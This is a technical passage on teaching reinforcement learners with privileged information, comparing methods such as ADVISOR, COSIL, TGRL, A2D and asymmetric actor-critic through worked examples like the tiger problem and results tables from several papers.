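The number α sets how quickly the weight falls as the teacher and the auxiliary actor diverge. In each round, the main policy acts for a fixed number of steps. The algorithm then gets the teacher's and the auxiliary actor's probabilities for every situation on that path, calculates the weights, and updates the main policy and the auxiliary actor. After training, only the main policy is needed.

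The comparison uses the auxiliary actor because it differs from the teacher only if it has failed to copy the teacher, while the main policy may differ for a good reason, such as having found behavior that earns more reward.

If the teacher always takes one definite action and the auxiliary actor gives that action probability p, the KL divergence is −log p and the weight simplifies to

w = p^α

| Probability p of the teacher's action | w for α = 4 | w for α = 10 | w for α = 20 |
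|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.01 | 0.00002 | below 0.00001 |
| 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.001 | below 0.00001 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.82 |

Weihs and colleagues searched over α = 4, 8, 16 and 32 on their small tasks, and used 10 and 20 for two tasks with realistic images. For a task in which three simulated agents steer by continuous forces, they used 0.01. At that value, a divergence of 10 still gives imitation a weight of 0.90, so imitation dominates almost everywhere.

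In Poisoned Doors, the auxiliary actor gives each unlocked door a probability of 1/3, so with α = 4 the imitation weight is 0.01 and the learner trains almost entirely on reward. It learns that the unlocked doors have a negative average reward and switches to the locked one. The code is the same in every episode, so if the teacher then supplies each next digit, the auxiliary actor soon learns to predict it, the imitation weight rises towards 1, and the learner memorises the code by imitation. Trial and error would probably not have found the code, because the roughly 300,000 training steps allow only about 27,000 attempts of 11 steps each, fewer than half the number of possible codes.

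### The experiments of 2020 and 2021

Weihs's team compared 15 training methods on 13 tasks. For Poisoned Doors and eight grid tasks, they trained each method 50 times with randomly chosen settings. They then estimated each method's reward with the best of ten random settings, so that no method benefited from more careful tuning.

The table shows some of the results. In the lava task, the learner crosses a 25-by-25 grid with ten rivers of lava, and one step into lava ends the attempt. The dark version has a smaller grid, and the learner sees nothing until it uses a light switch. The teacher sees everything and never touches the switch. In the random-advice version, the teacher's advice is random near the goal. The highest reward is 1.

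| Method | Poisoned Doors | Lava | Dark lava with switch | Lava, random advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Imitation, learner in control | −0.60 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Imitation, teacher in control | −0.62 | 0.88 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Imitation (teacher in control), then reinforcement learning | −0.50 | 0.94 | 0 | 0.74 |
| Fixed sum | −0.59 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.08 |
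| ADVISOR | 1 | 0.18 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Imitation (teacher in control), then ADVISOR | −0.13 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.83 |
| ADVISOR weights on recordings, plus reinforcement learning | 0 | 0.96 | 0 | 0.94 |

In the dark, the learner can't predict the teacher's steps and the imitation weight is low, so the learner is free to try the switch. Once the light is on, it can copy the teacher across the lava. Reinforcement learning alone also tries the switch at times, but it never learns to cross, so it gets no reward for turning on the light.

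Plain ADVISOR, however, earned only 0.18 on the ordinary lava task, far behind a learner that trained while the teacher was in control. When the learner is in control, it usually dies early and seldom sees the second half of the route. The main table reports the best of four ADVISOR variants for each task, and the variants that did well on ordinary lava earned nothing in the dark. An engineer who doesn't know which kind of task they have would need to try several variants.

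The team also used two navigation tasks in realistic 3D homes. In PointNav, the learner knows the direction and distance of its goal. In ObjectNav, it must search for an object of a given type, such as a baseball bat, while the teacher knows the shortest path. The table gives success rates.

| Task and stage of training | Reinforcement learning | Imitation | Fixed sum | ADVISOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
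| PointNav, after 10% | 54.7% | 35.5% | 56.7% | 67.3% |
| PointNav, at the end | 79.0% | 76.7% | 78.2% | 88.2% |
| ObjectNav, after 10% | 11.1% | 8.8% | 11.7% | 22.7% |
| ObjectNav, at the end | 31.6% | 13.6% | 19.8% | 29.9% |

ADVISOR learned faster on both tasks. On ObjectNav, reinforcement learning alone caught up and finished slightly ahead, though ADVISOR took more direct routes. ObjectNav is the task where the learner has to search, and imitation did worst there. A teacher that walks straight to the object may be most useful early in training, when the learner is still working out how to move through a room.

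The two-dimensional Lighthouse study mentioned earlier, in which the goal is in a random corner of a square grid, also tested other methods, all with a learning rate chosen to suit plain imitation. ADVISOR kept the learner's searches short regardless of how far the teacher and the learner could see. Imitation followed by reinforcement learning also helped, but less.

ADVISOR also did better than imitation alone when the teacher saw no further than the learner. It came within 5% of the best possible result in all 25 runs at every field of view. With a view of five squares, imitation with the learner in control did so in 52% of runs, and DAgger with a gradual handover in 24%. Weihs et al. suspect that the reward made the learner explore early and so more often reach places where the teacher's advice was easy to learn.

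### What ADVISOR's weight does not measure

A low weight means the auxiliary actor has failed to predict the teacher, and missing information is only one possible reason. The auxiliary actor predicts poorly at the start of training. With four actions to choose from, p is about 0.25 and w about 0.004, so training begins as almost pure reinforcement learning even on a task where imitation would work perfectly. The team suggests forecasting how good the auxiliary actor will eventually be, but didn't test this. The weight also stays low if the network is too small to recognise a distant obstacle, or if the teacher picks between two equally good routes for a reason the learner can't see, although copying it would be harmless. In all these cases, ADVISOR discounts useful advice.

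The weights also change what the learner copies. Suppose a teacher with definite actions takes action a in a share m(a) of the states that look alike. The auxiliary actor learns m(a), so each example of that action gets the weight m(a)^α, and the imitation part of the loss is smallest when the learner's probabilities are proportional to

m(a)^(α + 1)

In the tiger problem after one growl, the teacher's choices are split 85% to 15%. With α = 4, the imitation part favours choosing the likelier door more than 99.9% of the time. This avoids losing reward by copying the split, but the imitation part still favours opening a door over listening.

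The rarer advice gets almost no weight, and sometimes it is the advice that matters. In the delivery robot example, a car is coming in one case out of 100, the robot can't see it, and a collision gives a reward of −1,000. The teacher crosses in the other 99 cases, where w is 0.96, and its advice to turn back has a weight of about 0.00000001. Imitation therefore trains the robot to cross, and only the reward discourages it. If the reinforcement-learning loss is minus the reward, the two balance when the robot crosses about 10% of the time, with an average reward of −0.86. This is much better than the pure imitator's −8.9, but a robot that always turned back would get 0.

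Shenfeld, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *TGRL*, found a more serious weakness using a maze called Tiger Door. A corridor splits into two arms, one leading to a goal and the other to a trap, and the goal and trap swap places at random. The learner can't see which is which until it touches a button elsewhere in the maze. It can copy the teacher perfectly up to the split, so the imitation weight stays close to 1 until then. The weight falls only at the split, when the learner should already have left the teacher's route to touch the button. ADVISOR did about as well as plain imitation, which reaches the goal half the time. The dark lava task was easier in this respect because the learner lacked information from the first step and could remedy that on the spot.

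### Disagreement with the teacher as a cost

ADVISOR's loss judges each situation separately. In COSIL, the method that Nguyen and colleagues developed, disagreement with the teacher is a cost that the learner adds up over the whole episode:

total = sum over steps of ( reward − c × disagreement )

The disagreement is a divergence between the two policies or, for continuous actions, a squared difference. Because the learner maximises the total, it also has an incentive to reach situations where it can agree with the teacher later.

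One of the team's tasks, Car-Flag, illustrates this. A car must reach a green flag at one end of a track, but it learns which end only when it is near a blue flag. Suppose the penalty for disagreeing with the teacher is 1 per step until the car learns which end, and 0 afterwards. A car that finds out after five steps has a total penalty of 5, and one that wanders for 20 steps without finding out has a total penalty of 20. The imitation term thus favours visiting the blue flag, although the teacher never goes there.

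COSIL also adjusts c during training. The engineer chooses a target level of disagreement, and c rises when the average disagreement is above the target and falls when it is below. In Car-Flag, this did better than keeping c constant at any of four values or reducing it gradually from 1 to 0.

Across the robot tasks, COSIL either roughly matched or considerably outperformed a version of ADVISOR that the team had built on the same reinforcement-learning algorithm. The team then transferred one task to a real robot arm, which had to pick up the movable one of two identical-looking blocks and could find out which it was only by trying. COSIL's policy succeeded in eight of ten attempts and ADVISOR's in six. Both had succeeded in nine of ten in simulation, so Nguyen and his co-authors expect the difference to shrink with more trials.

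The paper also reports where COSIL does worse than simpler methods. In a grid maze where the teacher's route was almost the best route for the learner too, behaviour cloning beat both COSIL and ADVISOR. In another task, a robot finger has to find the larger of two bumps, and the teacher goes to it without visiting the smaller one. When the team added a penalty of 100 for staying on the larger bump without having visited the smaller one, reinforcement learning alone beat COSIL, and ADVISOR learned nothing.

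With COSIL, the engineer still has to guess a target for how much the learner should disagree with its teacher before knowing what the learner needs to do. Shenfeld et al. tested COSIL with eight targets on four tasks. With the best target for each task, it was competitive on three, but its average performance across all eight targets was much lower.

### Comparison with a learner trained on reward alone

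TGRL, short for Teacher Guided Reinforcement Learning, avoids guessing the weight on imitation. It trains two policies together, one on reward plus imitation and one on reward alone. The first, guided policy must earn at least as much reward as the second. If it earns less, imitating the teacher is reducing its reward, so TGRL lowers the weight on imitation.

Shenfeld and colleagues treat this requirement as a constraint and use a standard method, the Lagrange multiplier. Imitation has the weight

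c = c_max / (1 + λ)

where c_max is the largest weight allowed and λ is a number that can't fall below zero. After each round,

new λ = λ − μ × ( guided policy's reward − reward-only policy's reward )

where μ sets the size of the adjustment. Suppose c_max is 3, λ is 2 and μ is 0.1, so c is 1. If the guided policy is ahead by 10 points, λ falls to 1 and c rises to 1.5. If it is behind by 10, λ rises to 3 and c falls to 0.75.

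Each policy collects half of the attempts, and both learn from all of them. The team found this sharing necessary. On a difficult task, a reward-only policy trained only on its own attempts might learn nothing, and the guided policy would then meet the requirement however badly it performed.

The hardest test of TGRL was a simulated robot hand that had to turn a pen to a given angle by touch. The teacher knew the pen's position and speed, while the learner had to run its fingers along the pen to find out how it lay. The teacher succeeded 78% of the time. Reinforcement learning alone reached 47%, imitation 54% and TGRL 73%. TGRL's weight on imitation started high and fell during training, and none of the constant weights tested did as well.

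A learner trained with TGRL can also outperform a poor teacher. With a teacher that succeeded only 40% of the time, the learner reached a 100% success rate in Tiger Door. In a lava maze, where reinforcement learning alone never succeeded, it reached 65%.

Unlike ADVISOR, TGRL uses one weight for the whole task, so reducing the influence of bad advice also reduces that of good advice. The TGRL paper suggests weights that vary by situation as future work.

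### Turning the teacher into a source of reward

COSIL and TGRL penalise the learner for leaving the teacher's path whenever the imitation weight is above zero. In *Impossibly Good Experts and How to Follow Them*, Walsman, Zhang and colleagues (2023) give criteria that an expert must meet for a learner to need no reward. For experts that don't meet them, they propose ELF Distillation (Explorer Learning from Follower), and report that it beat strong alternatives on grid mazes and in Vizdoom, an environment based on the video game Doom.

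Shenfeld's group describe the idea as reward shaping. First, a follower imitates the teacher. A network then learns V, the future reward that the follower would earn from each situation. A second learner, the explorer, trains on

new reward = task reward + V(next situation) − V(present situation)

if later rewards count in full. Over an episode, each intermediate V appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so they cancel. What remains doesn't depend on the explorer's choices, which means that the best policy stays the same. Ng, Harada and Russell proved this in 1999.

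In the tiger problem with perfect hearing, the follower averages −45 if it hasn't listened and 10 if it has. Listening therefore earns the explorer −1 + 10 + 45 = 54. Opening a door without listening earns −45 + 45 = 0 on average. The difference between listening first and opening at once is 54, as in the original problem, but now the explorer gets the credit when it listens.

This depends on a good estimate of V in situations the follower never reaches, such as just after listening. Shenfeld et al. tested their own version of the method, which learned more slowly than the other teacher-based methods and did not do well on every task. Their version may be weaker than the original.

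### Finding the information-gathering action

Under all of these rules, the learner still has to find the useful action by chance. In the dark lava task, it only has to press a switch once, and a learner that tries actions at random soon does so. A longer detour is much harder to find. Suppose a button lies three steps off the teacher's path. A learner that picks evenly among four actions takes those three steps once in 64 attempts on average. A learner that follows its teacher closely, and gives each of those steps a probability of 1%, takes them once in a million attempts.

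Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that a learner that must depart far from its teacher may do worse than the teacher for a while before the new behaviour starts to earn more reward. Training can then get stuck at imitation, and they suggest adding a separate reward for exploring. Another option is to change the teacher so that it demonstrates the new behaviour itself.

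## Adapting the expert to what the learner can see

Engineers normally train a teacher to maximize its own reward, although only the learner will be deployed. Warrington and colleagues' method, A2D (adaptive asymmetric DAgger), instead trains the teacher to maximize the reward that a learner copying it would earn. On the frozen lake, such a teacher walks around the ice even though it can see the weak patch, because a learner that copied a shortcut across the ice would sometimes fall through.

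### Training the teacher for the learner's reward

As before, p(a | s) is the teacher's probability of taking action a in state s, and m(a | h) is the average of p(a | s) over states given the history h. A perfect imitator with history h takes action a with probability m(a | h).

An ordinary teacher maximises its own expected reward. The teacher in A2D maximises

J = expected total reward when m chooses the actions

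Calculating m directly would require many states that fit the same history, and a simulator can't easily produce them. A trained learner with probabilities q(a | h) therefore stands in for m. Both networks start untrained, and training repeats three steps:

1. The learner acts in the simulator, which records the states, histories, actions and rewards. The teacher may share control at first, but its share soon falls to zero.
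2. A policy-gradient update makes a recorded action more probable for the teacher if it led to more reward than expected, and less probable if it led to less.
3. The learner trains to copy the updated teacher.

In the second step, the teacher's parameters move in the direction of the average of

( p(a | s) / q(a | h) ) × A(a, h) × ∇ log p(a | s)

The advantage A(a, h) is how much more reward the learner gets on average by taking action a after history h than by acting as it usually does. The ratio corrects for the fact that the learner, not the teacher, chose the action.

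The advantage depends on the learner's history, not on the state. If two states look alike to the learner, an action has the same advantage in both, so the updates push the teacher toward the same action in both.

In the tiger problem with perfect hearing, the learner earns −45 on average if it opens either door without listening. The teacher sees the tiger, but its updates give both doors a value of −45. Listening has little value at first, because an untrained learner doesn't use what it hears. When the learner has listened, though, the right door earns 10 and the wrong one −100, so the teacher soon learns to open the right door in those cases, and the learner copies it. From then on, listening is worth 9, and the teacher also listens first.

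### What the theorem assumes

Warrington's team proves that an exact version of A2D brings the learner to the best policy possible with its own observations. The proof assumes that there is a teacher whose perfect imitator is this policy, that the learner's network can represent the imitator of any teacher, and that A2D solves both training problems exactly in every round. The task doesn't have to be identifiable, because A2D changes the teacher until the learner can copy it.

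The first assumption is easy to violate. Listening doesn't move the tiger, so a teacher whose only input is the tiger's position must act the same way before and after the learner listens. It therefore can't demonstrate listening first and then opening a door. To do that, its input must also include what the learner has heard.

Estimating the advantage can also bring back the problem that A2D is meant to solve. The simplest estimate uses the rewards from the recorded attempt. If the tiger is on the left and the learner happens to open the right-hand door, the recorded reward is 10, and the update credits it to the teacher's action in that state. The teacher then learns to open the correct door immediately.

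This happened in a small grid where the goal was one step away. The teacher earned 18 (20 for the goal minus 2 for the step), and the learner earned −42, the average of 18 and −102. A2D found the right policy when the team trained a separate network to predict the learner's future reward from its history and action. That network averages over many attempts, and so over the states the learner can't tell apart. Moving the goal one or two squares further away also solved the problem, because the value of the first step then came mostly from a learned estimate instead of a recorded reward.

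The team recommends starting without the extra network, since it must also be trained and tuned. They suggest adding it if the teacher still gets more reward than the learner, or if the two still assign different probabilities to actions.

### A2D on the grids and on the road

The two grid tasks from the section on imitation without loss were the main test. In Tiger Door, pressing the button that reveals the hazard carries no penalty, but the detour adds two steps, each with a reward of −2.

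| Task | Best possible with full state | Best learner | Plain imitation | A2D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake | 10.66 | 4 | −26.6 | about 4 |
| Tiger Door | 6 | 2 | −54 | about 2 |

The results come from 20 runs of each method. The divergence between teacher and learner rose early in training, while the teacher was still using the full state, then fell almost to zero. It stayed high with plain imitation.

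Reinforcement learning on the full state took about 80,000 steps to converge, and A2D needed about as many for teacher and learner combined. Reinforcement learning from images, with or without a privileged critic, did not reach a good policy within about 400,000 steps. But when Warrington and colleagues replaced the images with a short list of numbers containing the same partial information, ordinary reinforcement learning found the best policy about as quickly as A2D. The button was close enough for reinforcement learning to find by itself, so in these grids A2D mainly saved the learner from having to learn to interpret images through trial and error.

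The team tested driving in the CARLA simulator. A car approaches a parked truck, and in half the trials a child runs out from behind it. A hand-written expert that knows whether the child is there drives at the speed limit if the road is clear and slows down if it isn't. The camera can't see behind the truck, so a learner that imitates this expert speeds up and often brakes too late. A2D instead trained its own teacher, which learned to approach the truck in a way the learner could safely copy. Its learner avoided the collisions and got a higher reward than the imitator, but took longer to train. Reinforcement learning from the camera images gave poor and variable results.

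### Charging the teacher for disagreement

Another way to adapt a teacher is to let it pursue its own reward but subtract a penalty whenever the learner would act differently. Messikommer, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Student-Informed Teacher Training*, give the teacher the objective

expected total of ( reward − c × KL( teacher ‖ learner ) )

where c is the weight on disagreement. They base the penalty on a known bound on how much an imitator can lose:

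teacher's reward − learner's reward ≤ 2√2 × r_max × √ε / (1 − γ)²

Here r_max is the largest reward per step, ε is the average divergence, and γ is the discount factor, which multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. The bound shows why less disagreement helps, but it is too loose to use for choosing c. With γ = 0.99, r_max = 1 and ε = 0.01, it allows a loss of about 2,800, although the returns of two policies in such a task can differ by at most 200.

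As part of the reward, the penalty trains the teacher to avoid situations where the learner can't imitate it. As part of the training loss, it also pulls the teacher's action probabilities directly towards the learner's.

Calculating the penalty would normally require a camera image at every step, which would cancel much of the saving from training a teacher without images. The team therefore trains a third network, the proxy student, to predict the learner's actions from the teacher's inputs. The team then needs images for only a sample of situations, and uses them to train the learner and the proxy. All three networks share their final layers, which turn an internal summary of the situation into an action.

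One task was a maze in which the learner couldn't tell lava from safe path. An ordinary teacher walked through the middle, and the learners that imitated it failed. The penalised teacher walked round the maze, and its learner reached the goal in every test. The other tasks were flying a drone between pillars and opening a drawer with a robot arm. The table gives the learners' success rates.

| Training method | Drone | Drawer |
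|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5% | 16% |
| DAgger | 8% | 34% |
| COSIL, adapted by the team | 30% | 56% |
| Same networks, no penalty | 38% | 61% |
| Student-informed teacher | 46% | 88% |

The drone's teacher was given the distance to every pillar, so it didn't need to point the camera in the direction of flight. With the penalty, it learned to do so. Earlier drone-racing policies had learned this from a reward designed to encourage it, as in *Learning Deep Sensorimotor Policies for Vision-based Autonomous Drone Racing* (2022). In the drawer task, the penalised teacher learned to keep the arm from blocking the camera's view of the handle.

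The evidence for the penalty is stronger on the drawer than on the drone. On the drone, the penalty raised the success rate by 8 percentage points, but the rate varied by about 11 points between runs without the penalty, and there were only three runs of each method. Much of the improvement over DAgger also came from the shared layers, since the version without a penalty already did far better than DAgger. On the drawer, success fell to 74% when Messikommer's team removed the penalty from the reward and to 47% when they removed the direct pull on the teacher's probabilities.

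### Moving the teacher back to the learner

Li and colleagues propose Guided Policy Optimization, which keeps the teacher, called the guider, close to the learner by resetting the guider's policy to the learner's at the end of each round. In each round, the guider collects experience and improves by reinforcement learning with the full state, and the learner then copies it.

The game in which the left door pays 2 and the right door pays 1 shows why the reset matters. Suppose both policies start by choosing each door half the time, and one update shifts the guider by 5 percentage points per unit of reward. When the left door is correct, the guider's probability of choosing it rises from 50% to 60%. When the right door is correct, the probability of choosing left falls to 45%. The learner can't tell the cases apart, so it copies the average, 52.5%. The guider then resets to 52.5% in both cases.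 The learner's probability of choosing left rises a little each round, until it always chooses left and earns 1 on average.

Without the reset, the guider would go on to choose the correct door every time. The learner's average would return to 50% and its reward to 0.75. Both policies would have learned from the same rewards, but the size of the rewards affects the learner only while the guider's policy is still changing.

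The team proves that, with exact updates and a guider network that can represent any policy, the learner's policy changes just as it would under direct reinforcement learning. The method is still useful because learning from reward with incomplete information is noisy. Here the guider learns from reward using the full state, and the learner only has to copy the guider.

An exact reset would be slow in practice, and a guider slightly ahead of the learner collects more useful experience. One version of the method therefore penalises the guider for diverging from the learner, and adjusts the penalty to keep the divergence near a chosen level. The other version stops any update that would move an action's probability too far from the learner's. Both versions usually also train the learner on reward.

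Li's team tested the method on 28 tasks with simulated bodies. The learner got noisy readings without joint speeds, while the guider got exact readings that included them. Both versions of the method generally did better than reinforcement learning with a privileged critic, which did better than the other methods, including A2D. Methods with a separately trained teacher did well on only two of the seven bodies and got worse quickly as the noise increased. The team argues that A2D's limits on each update aren't enough to stop the teacher from drifting away from the learner, and that after that, most of the recorded experience no longer counts in the teacher's updates.

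However, a learner that only imitated the guider did worse on these tasks than one trained on reward with a privileged critic, so the extra training on reward was important. On memory games, imitation seemed to matter more. In one, the learner has to name the card it saw a certain number of steps ago, and the guider sees the answer. The answer is also in the learner's history, so the guider can safely stay further ahead of the learner.

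The method only works if the learner can remember enough. In the hardest version of a card-counting game, the learner's memory network couldn't keep track of the cards, and both versions of the method did worse than plain reinforcement learning. Letting the guider move further ahead of the learner helped in the easy version of the game and hurt in the hard one. The method ran only 10 to 20% slower than reinforcement learning with a privileged critic.

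### Hiding the information during the teacher's training

An engineer who knows what the learner can work out could remove everything else from the teacher's input. RAIL (Mammadov and colleagues, 2026) instead learns what to remove. One network summarises the teacher's observation and another summarises the learner's, and RAIL trains both to produce the same summary for the same moment and different summaries for different moments. Information that only the teacher has doesn't help the summaries match, so it tends to drop out of them. The teacher learns from reward but chooses its actions from its summary alone. At deployment, the learner's summary replaces the teacher's and the rest of the policy stays the same.

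The networks that produce the summaries must not be trained on the reward. Otherwise they would learn to encode the hidden information again, because it helps the teacher get a higher reward. For this reason, *Teacher-Student Representational Alignment for Reinforcement Learning-Driven Imitation Learning* (2026) also trains the summaries and the policy in alternating phases with separate objectives.

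RAIL did best on the object-collecting task described earlier. Mammadov's team criticises the penalty in student-informed training because it changes the task's objective and requires a weight that is sensitive to the environment. On the drawer task, though, Messikommer and colleagues found success rates between 77% and 95% for weights from 0.025 to 0.1, and the smallest weight did best. That is fairly robust, but the test covered only one task and a fourfold range of weights.

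### When a mismatch penalty teaches the wrong thing

A penalty for disagreement, like the divergence in the example of the robot crossing the road, ignores how bad a wrong action would be. In the tiger problem with perfect hearing, a teacher that opens the correct door at once earns 10 and disagrees with its imitator by 0.69, so its total is 10 − 0.69c, where c is the weight on the penalty. A teacher that listens first earns 9 with no disagreement. Listening first therefore gives the higher total only if c is above about 1.44. With c = 1, the teacher never listens and the learner still earns −45. The threshold would be the same if the tiger's penalty were −1,000, because the teacher never opens the tiger's door. A2D's teacher has no such threshold because its objective includes the learner's loss.

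Too large a weight can make the teacher avoid difficult behaviour, especially early in training, when the learner can't yet copy it. Suppose that crossing a room takes 20 steps and earns a reward of 5, and that an untrained learner disagrees with the teacher by 0.5 at each step. With c = 1, crossing gives the teacher a total of 5 − 10 = −5. Standing still gives it 0 once the learner has copied that, which is easy. The teacher may then stop trying to cross before the learner has had time to learn how. This didn't happen in the experiments, where the penalised drawer teacher always succeeded and earned more reward than the ordinary one, possibly because it learned to grasp the handle on the first attempt.

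All of these methods still have to find the information-gathering action. A2D's learner has to press the button sometimes before the teacher can get credit for it, and Warrington's team set the bonus for random behaviour ten times higher than in their ordinary reinforcement learning to keep A2D from settling too early. RAIL's teacher, which has no more information than the learner, has to discover that turning round is useful, but it searches using compact inputs instead of images, which takes less computation.

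Adapting the teacher also loses some of the efficiency that makes using one attractive. An ordinary teacher can train robots with different cameras, but an adapted one depends on a particular learner's sensors, and RAIL needs the learner's observations throughout the teacher's training.

All of these methods also need a teacher that training can change. Recordings of a human demonstrator are fixed, and a planning program with hand-written rules has no parameters for a gradient to adjust. An engineer can still limit what a driving planner sees, but the planner won't adapt to the learner's failures.

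## Giving the extra information to the critic only

The asymmetric actor-critic method gives privileged information only to the critic. The learner can benefit from this information without copying a teacher, so engineers need neither a teacher nor a way to adapt one.

### How a critic trains an actor

The actor is the policy in training. The critic estimates V, the total reward that the actor will earn from the present moment to the end of the episode. After every step, the algorithm calculates

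error = reward + V(next moment) − V(present moment)

The algorithm makes the action more likely if the error is positive and less likely if it is negative. It also uses the error to move the critic's estimate for the current step towards the reward plus the estimate for the next step.

Only the actor runs after training, so the critic can use information that the actor will never have. In *Asymmetric Actor Critic for Image-Based Robot Learning*, Pinto, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) gave the actor camera images and the critic a short list of exact positions and speeds from the simulator, so the critic did not have to learn to interpret pixels. On their simulated tasks, which included lifting a block with a robot arm, the learner did much better with this critic than with one that used images.

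The team also trained an expert on the exact state and used DAgger to train a second policy to imitate it. The imitating policy learned faster at first, but its performance levelled off below that of the policy trained with the privileged critic. The team also tested each method on a physical arm, with five attempts at each task.

| Task | Privileged critic | Critic on images | DAgger | Behaviour cloning |
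|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a block | 5 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Push a block forward | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Move a block to a target | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the same privileged critic, the learner still failed all 15 attempts when it trained without hindsight experience replay, which relabels a failed attempt as a success at reaching wherever it ended. It also failed all 15 when the simulator didn't vary colours, lighting and camera position during training. Later comparisons were less one-sided. In Mu's 2024 test, DAgger beat a reinforcement learner with a privileged critic on more tasks than it lost.

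Pinto's team suggests that DAgger may have levelled off because the expert relied on information that the images lacked. But Baisero and Amato (2022), in *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, note that each image showed virtually the whole workspace. If so, missing information could explain little of the plateau, and these tasks would not have exposed a weakness in the method.

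### What goes wrong when the critic sees only the state

The actor's next actions depend on its history, so if the critic receives only the state, its estimate cannot reflect what the actor has observed.

In the tiger problem, listening leaves the tiger where it is, so the state is the same before and after. The error for listening is therefore

−1 + V(s) − V(s) = −1

whatever the critic has learned. Listening gets its own cost as its score and no share of the reward that it makes possible. With perfect hearing, the correct score is 54 for an actor that opens a door at random unless it has heard a growl, as in the earlier example of reward shaping.

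The actor may still learn to listen, because the algorithm in effect compares actions, and opening a door blindly can score worse than listening. Suppose the actor listens in a share p of its games. The state-only critic settles on the average total for a game, 54p − 45. Relative to that estimate, opening blindly scores −54p on average and listening scores −1, so listening scores higher when p is above 1/54, or about 2%. Below that share, training pushes the actor toward never listening.

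With 85% reliable hearing, the actor stops listening too early. The best policy opens a door at a lead of three growls and earns about 5.2. At a lead of two, listening further is worth more (7.8) than opening (6.7). But the state-only critic's estimate is 5.2 at every point of the game, so opening at a lead of two scores about +1.5 and listening scores −1. Training therefore moves the actor towards opening at a lead of two, a policy that earns about 4.0.

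Baisero and Amato use a task called Heaven-Hell. An agent in a corridor comes to a fork with two exits, one with a reward of 1 and the other −1. A priest at a third dead end can tell the agent which is which. The state consists of the agent's position and the position of the good exit. When the agent returns to the fork after seeing the priest, the state is the same as before the detour, so V is the same. The detour gives no reward, so apart from discounting, the errors along it add up to zero. In the paper's experiments, the state-only critic gave identical values at the fork whether or not the agent had visited the priest.

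The general argument is short. Two different histories can lead to the same belief, for example when an agent looks round a room by turning left four times or right four times. A policy may act differently after each, and then its expected future reward differs too. But an average of V(s) over the belief must be the same for both. So for at least one of the two histories,

V(h) ≠ Σ_s b(s) V(s)

where b(s) is the belief and V(h) is the expected future reward given the history.

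The bias can appear even when the actor has nothing to search for. Another of the paper's examples can be pictured as a machine with a lamp. The machine is permanently good or permanently bad, with equal probability. A good machine always shows green, and a bad one shows green or red at random. The actor presses the button that matches the lamp and gets a reward of 1 only for pressing green. With a discount factor of 0.9, a good machine has a value of 10 and a bad one 5. After one green light, the machine is good with probability 2/3, so averaging the two values over this belief gives 8.33, but the true value is 8.5. The average is too low because the bad machine's value of 5 is calculated with a one-half chance of pressing green at the current step, but the actor has just seen green and will certainly press it.

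The paper also proves that V(s) generally has no single correct value. The same state can occur early or late in an episode, after histories that lead to different behaviour, and the state alone doesn't determine how to weight those histories. Training still produces an estimate, but it depends on the mix of histories in the latest data.

### A critic on the history and the state together

Baisero and Amato repair the method by giving the critic both the actor's history and the state. The history determines how the actor will behave, and the state determines how the world will respond. The proof that this critic is unbiased takes one step. Split the average future reward after history h according to the state:

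V(h) = Σ_s b(s) × (average future reward given h and s) = Σ_s b(s) V(h, s)

This is the ordinary rule for combining averages of subgroups. Suppose the actor hears one growl on the left and then opens the right-hand door. V(h, s) is 10 if the tiger is on the left and −100 if it is on the right. The actor believes these states have probabilities 0.85 and 0.15, so the weighted average is 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5, the value in the tiger table.

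The same averaging works for the value of each action. Each update changes the probability of an action given the history in proportion to that action's value. The state affects only the value, so over many updates the values for different states average to the value for the history.

It is less obvious why the state should help, since V(h) already contains everything the update needs. The paper argues that in theory the critic could use a state drawn at random from the belief instead of the true one, with the same bias and variance. The paper conjectures that the state helps because it is a compact hint about the belief, which a network would otherwise have to work out from a long history.

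They tested the critics on eight navigation tasks that required searching or memory, with 20 runs of each method. Only the critic with history and state solved the two versions of Heaven-Hell. It was also best in two shopping tasks, where the agent has to ask where an item is, remember the answer and fetch it. On the other four tasks it matched the better of the two simpler critics. The state-only critic failed completely on four tasks, learned a worse policy on two, and collapsed after initial progress on another. It did well on Car-Flag, where a car has to visit a blue flag to learn where its goal is, so the bias doesn't always prevent a learner from gathering information.

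### Why the state makes the critic easier to train

*A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Lambrechts, Ernst and Mahajan, 2025) explains the benefit through the actor's limited memory. Most actors work from a summary, such as the last few observations. Histories that lead to different beliefs can produce the same summary, which the paper calls aliasing.

Their example modifies the tiger problem. An agent may start in front of a door or already inside a room. The treasure room gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, and the tiger's room gives none. Labels outside show which door is which, but both rooms are dark inside. The actor remembers only its latest observation and always walks in. With a discount factor of 0.9, the treasure room has a value of 10 and the tiger's room has a value of 0.

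A critic that sees only what the actor sees has a single value for "dark", 5. It learns the value of each door from the value of what comes next, so both doors get 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. The true values are 9 for the treasure door and 0 for the tiger's. The actor can read the labels, but this critic gives it no reason to prefer either door. If the critic also receives the true state, it has separate values for the two dark rooms and learns the correct value for both doors.

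The theorem compares upper bounds on the critic's error after a given amount of training, with and without access to the state. Both bounds contain a term that shrinks with more updates, a term for the limits of the function that represents the critic, and a term for a mismatch in the training data. Without the state, the bound has an additional term that grows with the difference between the belief about the state given the full history and the belief given only the summary. More training doesn't reduce this term. When the critic receives both the state and the summary, the term is zero, and the aliasing terms in the actor's bound also disappear.

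The result applies to critics that are linear in fixed features and to a summary that doesn't change during training, whereas most engineers train a neural network to produce the summary. It compares upper limits, so it doesn't prove that the privileged critic always learns faster. Lambrechts and colleagues also note that one remaining term may be larger with the privileged critic, because the actor's update has to fit scores that vary with a state the actor can't see.

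### Averaging the critic over the belief

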